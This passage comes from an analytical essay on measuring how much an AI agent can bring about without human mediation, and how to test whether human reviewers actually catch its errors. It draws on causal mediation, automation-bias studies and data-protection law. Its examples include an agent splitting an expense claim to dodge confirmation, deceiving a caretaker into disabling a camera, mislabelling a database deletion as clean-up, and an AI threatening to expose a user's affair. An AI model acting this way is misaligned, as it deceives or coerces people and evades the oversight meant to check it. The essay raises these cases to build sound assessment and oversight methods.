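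A human investor doesn't either, though. The exchange and the courts treat an order the same way whether a customer placed it on a system's advice or an agent placed it directly, so both orders depend on their recognition. That doesn't remove the difference between a system that needs the customer to place the order and one that doesn't. Timaite and Castelle describe language models with tools as able to "directly affect external reality", and an assessment of efficacy needs little more than that. Someone who accepts their theory can use the result of the assessment without calling it agency. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies may present products as agents to shift blame onto the products. A list of who approved and carried out each action makes that harder.

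Chan and colleagues discuss the related charge that AI agency is a myth that hides human labour. They agree that the labour is real and often exploitative, but conclude that the agency is also real, and that people who rule it out will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to machines. For efficacy, it matters when the labour takes place. Workers who labelled training data helped to build the system, whereas a remote worker who quietly completes the tasks that a service cannot handle is mediating, even if the service is advertised as automated.

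Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame, which includes where one draws the system's boundary, which causal variables one uses to find the source of its actions, and what one counts as a goal. They illustrate the boundary choice with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person's stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Dung would presumably agree with the objection, since Dung holds that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour and does not exist only relative to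 an interpreter.

Assessors can agree on a system's efficacy even though it depends on the frame, just as two people who measure a train's speed from the platform will agree. Once the assessors have agreed on the boundary, the effect and the kinds of help that count, whether somebody must approve an order is a matter of fact. They have to state the frame along with the finding.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because their goals are not their own. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas a machine-learning system optimises an outcome its designers chose. They consider the machine's goal-directedness more apparent than real. If they are right, no current AI system has efficacy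 in Dung's sense, because efficacy requires goals.

Dung, by contrast, wants an account of agency to be origin-neutral, meaning that it should not exclude a being by definition because a designer produced it rather than evolution. Natural selection gave the bacterium its goal of survival, so an outside origin cannot by itself make a goal unreal. Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival benefits the bacterium while filing receipts does nothing for Claude, and origin-neutrality does not remove that difference. Dung adopts the requirement partly because an account that ruled out artificial agents could not describe how AI systems differ in agency, but concedes that investigation might show that agency does depend on origin.

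Whose goals a system pursues doesn't determine whether someone has to act between its output and the effect. Formosa and colleagues grant some machines a "basic machine autonomy", which separates a self-driving car from a remote-controlled one. A reader who shares their doubts about calling the self-driving car an agent can still ask whether a person must press a button before it brakes. Part of their case is also out of date. They describe language models as static systems that respond mechanically to prompts, but an agent like Claude Code acts, observes the result and adjusts its next step until the task is done.

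### Listing the paths

After setting the boundary, the assessor lists every path from an output to an effect. It helps to work from both ends, noting what each of the system's tools can change and also looking for everything that could cause the effects that matter, such as money leaving an account. The orchestration code, the ordinary software that runs an agent, is a good place to look. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from this code alone, which avoids the cost and risk of letting the agent act. But the code doesn't show what the staff do, so the assessor also has to watch and question them.

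On each path, the assessor marks the steps that a person must carry out or allow, and separately lists anyone who only watches but can step in. Suppose a company uses an agent like Anthropic's for receipts and requires confirmation only for claims above $100. Part of the list might look like this.

| Output | Effect | Step that needs a person | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim up to $100 | Claim enters the expense system | None | The employee, while the agent is working |
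| Claim above $100 | Claim enters the expense system | The employee confirms it | The employee, while the agent is working |
| Any claim | Company pays the employee | An accountant releases the money | The accountant's manager |
| Email asking a hotel for a missing receipt | Email reaches the hotel | None | Nobody |
| Command to delete a duplicate photo | Photo disappears from the shared drive | None | Nobody |

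The agent has efficacy for small claims, emails and deletions, but not for payments. It could also avoid needing the employee's confirmation for a $150 dinner by entering it as two claims of $75. Because an agent may be able to bypass a human step by taking another path to the same effect, the assessor should grade each effect by the path that needs the least human involvement.

Lists of this kind are easy to get wrong, so they are worth testing. The assessor can run a copy of the system that cannot do any damage, revoke a single permission and see which effects stop.

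### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to separate the effect a cause has through an intermediate step from the effect it has directly. A classic example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The pill's direct effect would therefore raise the risk of clots while its indirect effect lowered it, and a study of the total effect alone might show no increase in risk.

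In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) defines these effects by what would happen if we changed one thing and held another fixed. Let X be the system's output, Z the human step and Y the effect. We compare an output x with a reference output x₀, for example "yes" with "no". Y(x) is the value Y would take if we set the output to x, and Z(x) is what the person would then do. Y(x, z) is the value Y would take if we set the output to x and the human step to z. E is the average over all cases.

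- Total effect: TE = E(Y(x)) − E(Y(x₀))
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(z) = E(Y(x, z)) − E(Y(x₀, z))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E(Y(x, Z(x₀))) − E(Y(x₀))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E(Y(x₀, Z(x))) − E(Y(x₀))

The controlled direct effect is the change in outcome when the output changes but the person does the same thing, z, in both cases. The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when the output changes but the person does whatever they would have done under the reference output. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when the output stays at the reference but the person acts as they would have under the new one.

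The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but may not in other models. Pearl shows that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x₀. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) defines the direct effect slightly differently, holding the intermediate step at its level under the new output, so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total.

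The choice between natural and controlled direct effects can change an assessment. Suppose an agent's payment tool works only while a clerk is logged in, and the clerk logs in only when the agent recommends a payment. A "yes" from the agent leads to a payment and a "no" does not, so the total effect is 1. But the natural direct effect is 0, because a "yes" produces no payment while the clerk is logged out. The natural indirect effect is also 0, because a "no" produces no payment when the clerk is logged in. Only the controlled direct effect with the clerk logged in, which is 1, shows that the agent can pay by itself whenever someone leaves the account open. Pearl gives a similar medical case, in which a drug works only in combination with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. An assessor should therefore work out the controlled direct effect for each thing the person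 might do.

### A clerk who follows 97% of recommendations

Suppose an AI system recommends "yes" or "no" on applications for parking permits. A clerk reads each recommendation and enters a decision, and no permit goes out without that entry. The clerk follows the recommendation 97% of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no", so an applicant has a 97% chance of getting a permit after a "yes" and a 3% chance after a "no".

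TE = 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94

The permit depends only on what the clerk enters. If we change the recommendation from "no" to "yes" but keep the clerk's entry as it would have been after the "no", the chance of a permit stays at 0.03.

NDE = 0.03 − 0.03 = 0

The controlled direct effect is also 0, whichever decision we make the clerk enter. If instead we keep the recommendation at "no" and have the clerk enter what they would have entered after a "yes", the chance rises to 0.97.

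NIE = 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94

The whole effect passes through the clerk, who also changes some of the results. In 1,000 applications, the clerk departs from the recommendation 30 times, so 30 applicants get a different decision from the one recommended. If software carried out every recommendation instead, the total effect would be 1. The clerk reduces it by 0.06 rather than 0.03 because the departures both lower the chance of a permit after a "yes" and raise it after a "no".

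These calculations assume that 0.97 and 0.03 describe what the recommendation causes, which the office's records alone cannot establish. A good system recommends approving strong applications, and a careful clerk would approve most of the same ones without looking at the screen, so the records could show 97% agreement even if the recommendations had no influence. To rule this out, an assessor would have to vary the recommendation on otherwise comparable applications. Repeating the same application works for software that can be restored to the same saved state, but a clerk may remember it.

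Other arrangements give different combinations of results.

| Arrangement | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Outcomes the clerk changes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues the decision, no clerk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk must enter the decision and always follows the recommendation | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clerk must enter the decision and follows 97% of recommendations | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 30 |
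| Software issues the decision unless the clerk reverses it, which happens in 3% of cases | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 30 |
| Clerk must enter the decision and tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Whether a human is on the path is therefore a separate finding from whether that human makes a difference. If a clerk must enter every decision but always follows the recommendation, the clerk is on the only path, but applicants would fare the same without one. A clerk who can reverse decisions, and reverses 3% of them, is not a necessary step but changes as many outcomes as one who must enter every decision and follows 97% of recommendations. On Dung's scale, the software has no efficacy wherever the clerk must make the entry, even if the clerk never disagrees with it. Reporting only that grade would leave out how closely the decisions follow the software.

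The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on how the assessor describes the clerk's step, which is consistent with Abel and colleagues' argument about the choice of variables. If the assessor recorded only whether the clerk agreed or disagreed, the formulas would give a direct effect of 0.94 even where no permit can go out until the clerk types something. A safer test is to ask what would happen if the clerk went home. The clerk is in the loop if applications pile up, and was at most on the loop if permits keep going out. This test doesn't measure how many decisions the clerk would have changed by staying.

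## Testing whether human review changes the outcome

The parking clerk who follows 97% of recommendations changes 30 decisions in every 1,000. The clerk corrects every mistake if those 30 are exactly the applications the system got wrong, but corrects none and adds 30 new ones if the system got them all right. The approval rate is 97% either way, so an assessor cannot use it to tell real review from nominal review, in which the reviewer hardly ever changes the outcome even when the system is wrong. The assessor needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops.

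Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The approval rate A is then:

A = 1 − ec − (1 − e)f

If 10% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer approves 97% of all outputs, the reviewer can catch at most 30% of the errors, because they reject only 3% of outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the approval rate is the same, the reviewer could be catching anywhere from 0 to 100% of the errors. The approval rate is therefore least informative for reliable systems, which people are also most tempted to stop checking.

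### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compared this classifier with human reviewers.

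A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

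Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

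The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so both stopped 143 − 6 = 137. Of all 1,053 commands, neither stopped 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

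Requiring approval from both the human and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% and the human alone 13.6%, so adding human review to the classifier raises the share stopped by only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers also did worst where a second check was most needed. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second checker reduces error only insofar as it fails on different cases from the first. They propose that hospitals count the cases that both a doctor and a model get wrong and compare the count with what independent errors would produce. In the coding study, independent errors would produce about 100 shared failures (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). The actual number was 110,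 or 1.1 times as many.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair of checkers whose ratio exceeds a threshold such as 1.2. This pair could not have exceeded that threshold, because the ratio would have been only 1.16 even if the testers had approved all 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The ratio is not very informative when one checker misses nearly everything, so an assessor should also report how many errors each checker caught that the other missed.

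The classifier counts as part of Claude Code under the boundary rule for approving programs, because Anthropic runs both as one deployment. Auto mode therefore removes a human mediator and raises the agent's efficacy. If the study is right, auto mode also reduces the number of dangerous commands that run. Anthropic found a similar pattern among real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. In these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

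The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers were working outside their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command destroyed something. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance on AI was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

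Other features of the study should have made the testers' task easier. The commands were clearly dangerous, and people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them. Developers protecting a live project might well catch more than 13.6%, but a high approval rate would not be evidence that they do.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how often users catch unsafe actions, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted the work done differently. Still, the gap shows that people who approve nearly every command are willing to refuse other things.

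One likely reason is that users can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas a plan comes before the work starts and covers all of it. Users can also compare a plan with their own idea of what the project should achieve, but few have expectations about an individual command.

Users may also find it easier to refuse a plan, since they can ask for a change before any work depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Anthropic's figures do not show how much each of these explanations contributes.

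People can find errors when that is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. These rates may not apply to Claude Code's users, who are trying to get a program written rather than proofreading.

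Even with auto mode, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people review rare, serious requests more carefully than frequent, routine ones. The fall from 17% to 5% makes this plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Many recent experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their answers with a known diagnosis.

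In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

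In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

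| Experiment | Reviewers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians trained in AI | 84.9% | 73.3% (wrong in three of six cases) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
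| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience in the task helped in both radiology experiments. It protected the advanced residents almost completely, but there were only ten, and they read descriptions rather than images. The accuracy of Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still fell by 37 percentage points. General training in AI did not prevent the problem among Qazi's physicians.

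Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without deferring to it, so an assessor who counts every match as deference will overestimate how often they defer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the physician listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

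A cleaner measure is to have people answer alone first, then count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure outside medicine and found automation bias rates of 9.0% among members of the public and 3.9% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point.

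These rates are much lower than the 86% of testers who approved a dangerous command. This may be partly because the pathologists had already formed their own view, whereas someone clicking through prompts may never form one. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

People sometimes correct a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The checkers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (a catch rate of 48%) and wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones (a false rejection rate of 5%). Their odds of correcting a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them whether the AI or a radiologist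 had done the first reading raised the share of all cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. They had received a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

Warnings on individual cases can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

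### The legal test of meaningful human involvement

Lawmakers have to deal with nominal review because a company could otherwise escape the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists the exceptions, which include decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

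The EU's Court of Justice considered how far Article 22 of the GDPR reaches in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay, and a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would lose the article's protection whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

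The Court was therefore concerned with how closely the outcome followed the score, which is different from the catch rate. A bank could draw strongly on a very accurate score and still have staff who caught the score's few mistakes.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) emphasises that Uber owed its drivers or customers no less human involvement because it had built the system itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the problem of nominal review would remain.

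The United Kingdom changed its version of the article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on this came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make many such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

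The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. It sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Review by a clerk who approves everything would satisfy this weaker test, because the clerk has the opportunity to reject a decision, but it could fail the general one.

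The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has made the general test more specific. Its *Meaningful human involvement* says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO had already warned in 2019 that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO published a draft of its new guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming in November.

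Reviewers need authority, discretion and competence to carry out real review, but having them doesn't establish that real review happens. Anthropic's testers were professionals who were free to refuse any command, yet most of them approved a dangerous one. An organisation would have a stronger case that its human involvement is meaningful if it also measured what its reviewers catch. The legal test is also narrower than an assessment of efficacy, because it covers only significant decisions about people and would not normally apply to an agent that deletes a company's files.

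### Planting errors

An assessor can plant errors, also called seeded errors, to see whether the reviewer stops them, knowing in advance which outputs are wrong. If the assessor waited for real mistakes instead, someone would first have to identify them, and that can be uncertain. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes drafted by three AI products and found that between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. Changing only the instructions to the AI that checked the candidate errors moved the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

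The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes in kind and difficulty, and the reviewer must be able to detect them from the information available. For an agent that files receipts, the errors might include a duplicate claim or a hotel bill with the wrong amount. To prevent a mistaken approval from doing harm, the assessor should either change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic's vendor did, or block the action at a later step.

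The reviewers should be the people who normally do the job, tested during their own work with their usual workload. They should know that tests take place but not when. Planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who see one on every third screen will start hunting for them. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* deliberately used a higher density of errors than the 14.6% its researchers found in real reports, and they caution that the results reflect detection ability under stress-test conditions. The assessor should place the errors at random points, early and late in a session, and record how many correct outputs the reviewers reject.

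The number of errors to plant depends on how precise the result has to be. With n independent errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch about half of the errors, a test with 100 planted errors measures their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, and a test with 400 measures it to within about 5. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer, since a system that is wrong 1% of the time produces about 100 errors in 10,000 outputs.

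Testing ten reviewers on ten errors each reveals less about reviewers in general than testing 100 reviewers on one error each, because a careless reviewer will probably miss most of their ten. Statisticians account for this by dividing the total number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ measures how similar results from the same reviewer tend to be. If ρ is 0.2, the ten reviewers' 100 errors provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

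Measuring whether a human and an automated checker fail on the same cases takes far more data. In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a pair with independent errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The catch rate shows real review only if it is clearly higher than the rate at which the reviewer rejects correct outputs. The clerk who tosses a coin catches half of all errors, but also rejects half of all correct recommendations. The catch rate must also be high enough to keep the number of missed errors within what the organisation can tolerate. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a year and 1% are wrong, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors lets about 86 through, while one who catches 90% lets 10 through.

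The organisation should set the minimum catch rate before the test. Suppose it requires reviewers to catch at least half of all errors, and the assessor plants one error for each of 100 reviewers. The results might lead to these findings.

| Errors caught | 95% confidence interval | Correct outputs rejected | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 52% to 71% | 4% | Real review |
| 55 of 100 | 45% to 64% | 4% | Undecided, so plant more errors |
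| 13 of 100 | 8% to 21% | 3% | Some attention, but far too little |
| 1 of 100 | 0% to 5% | 1% | Nominal review |
| 62 of 100 | 52% to 71% | 60% | Rejections hardly depend on whether the output is wrong |

If reviewers fail, their working conditions may be the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making sure reviewers know they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and not penalizing their careers for slowing the work down. The assessor should repeat the test after any such change and after any major update to the model, because a new version may make mistakes the reviewers have not learned to spot.

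If a human approves a system's actions with little or no checking, the system still has no efficacy in Dung's sense, but the approval offers almost no protection against its mistakes. An assessor who reports that a human is in the loop should therefore also report what share of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches.

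## Effects that work through persuading, paying or deceiving people

A reviewer can stop an effect that a system would otherwise produce, but people can also help a system produce effects it could not produce alone. A chatbot without tools cannot send money to a charity, but it can persuade a user to send some. An agent that cannot carry a crate of beer can pay somebody to carry it if it has a budget.

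On a strict view, these effects do not count towards efficacy, because they depend on a person acting on the system's output, and that person could decline. Dung takes this view of any system that merely presents information that a human then acts on. On a wider view, influence over people is causal power just as much as control of a motor is. Krook (2026) comes close to this view in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, arguing that an agent that can hire people gains their physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects, and even their senses, since it can ask a worker whether some food smells bad.

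Both views have awkward consequences. Under the strict view, a chatbot that talks thousands of people into donating scores zero, the same as one that nobody reads. The wider view credits an advisory system with efficacy over every trade its customers place, so it treats that system the same as one that places the orders itself.

Deception makes the strict view harder to apply. Dung claims that we can see how far a system relies on others, except when deception is involved, but does not say how deception would mislead an observer. A system might ask for help it doesn't need and so look more dependent than it is. It might also get someone to cause an effect without knowing it, and an observer would then see a willing helper and attribute the effect to that person's choice.

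### When another person's choice breaks the causal chain

Courts often decide whether someone who started a chain of events also caused what another person did next. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and as the flames die down, someone else deliberately pours petrol on them. The person who poured the petrol caused the resulting forest fire, but if a breeze had revived the flames instead, the man with the cigarette would have caused it. An act done by mistake, in ignorance or under duress does not normally break the chain, because it is not fully voluntary.

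This suggests a criterion for AI systems. If the person knows what they are bringing about and decides for their own reasons, the effect is their doing and the system has only influenced them. Otherwise, the system has used them more like a tool.

An investor who reads a recommendation to buy Ford stock, agrees with it and places the order meets both conditions. The system supplied the reason for buying, but it became the investor's own because the investor weighed it and could have rejected it. A reason doesn't have to originate with the person, because otherwise acting on advice would never count as deciding.

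A deceived helper fails the first condition. Suppose a warehouse camera is about to record a theft, and an agent tells the caretaker that the camera is overheating and needs unplugging. The caretaker knows that the camera will stop recording but not that this will hide a theft. In criminal law, such a person is an "innocent agent". Krook gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder.

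When an AI agent pays a worker to do one step of a task with a hidden purpose, the criterion gives different answers for different effects. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent plans a bank robbery and hires people to rent a van and drive it somewhere. A driver who doesn't know about the robbery still knows where the van is going and has chosen to take it there for the money. The driver has therefore made an informed choice to deliver the van, but not to help rob the bank. The assessor has to apply the criterion to each effect separately, as when judging efficacy itself.

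Knowledge also comes in degrees. Krook points out that a worker who suspects a crime but prefers not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. Nobody knows all the consequences of their actions, so the assessor needs a way to tell which gaps in their knowledge matter, for example by telling the person the missing fact and seeing whether they would still go ahead. The caretaker would presumably leave the camera on, but a courier who learned that the parcel contained a birthday present would still deliver it.

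The second condition addresses threats. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. A user who gave in would know what they were doing but would hardly be deciding freely. Ordinary payment is different because the worker can turn the job down and be no worse off than before.

The criterion also applies to people who approve a system's actions. Suppose a coding agent describes a command as a routine clean-up, a user approves it, and the command deletes a customer database. The user allowed only a clean-up, so nobody allowed the deletion and the approval step does not mediate it.

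Hart and Honoré thought that a persuader is connected to what the other person does through a distinct kind of relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act. Criminal law likewise treats people who encourage or assist someone else's crime separately, as accessories. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen and was later found with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The chatbot had called the plan "very wise", and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Chail knew what he was planning, though his mental illness makes it less clear how freely he chose it. Krook thinks that a human who had written the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

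One objection is that Hart and Honoré were concerned with who is responsible for harm, while efficacy concerns what a system can bring about. Their account treats a liar who has deceived somebody the same way whether everyone believes the liar or hardly anyone does. The criterion can sort effects into kinds, but experiments are needed to measure how much power a system has over people.

### How far AI systems can move people

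*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

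The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had a neutral chat. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

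The money moved only when the participant gave it, so in Pearl's terms the whole 21.3 pence is an indirect effect and the direct effect is zero. On Dung's scale, the AI would have no efficacy with respect to the donations, although it raised more than people who raise money for a living.

The donors knew they were giving to a charity, which makes them more like the investor than the caretaker. How well informed they were depends on whether what they heard was true, and people in the policy experiments were poor judges of that. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. An assessor therefore has to check a system's claims rather than rely on the people it persuaded to report deception.

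Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. This may matter less, given the evidence they cite that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

The AI's advantage depended on how the researchers configured the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, which fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits. A deployer may therefore be able to make a system less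 persuasive by capping the length and speed of its messages, without changing the model.

Most of the AI's effect on participants' policy views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

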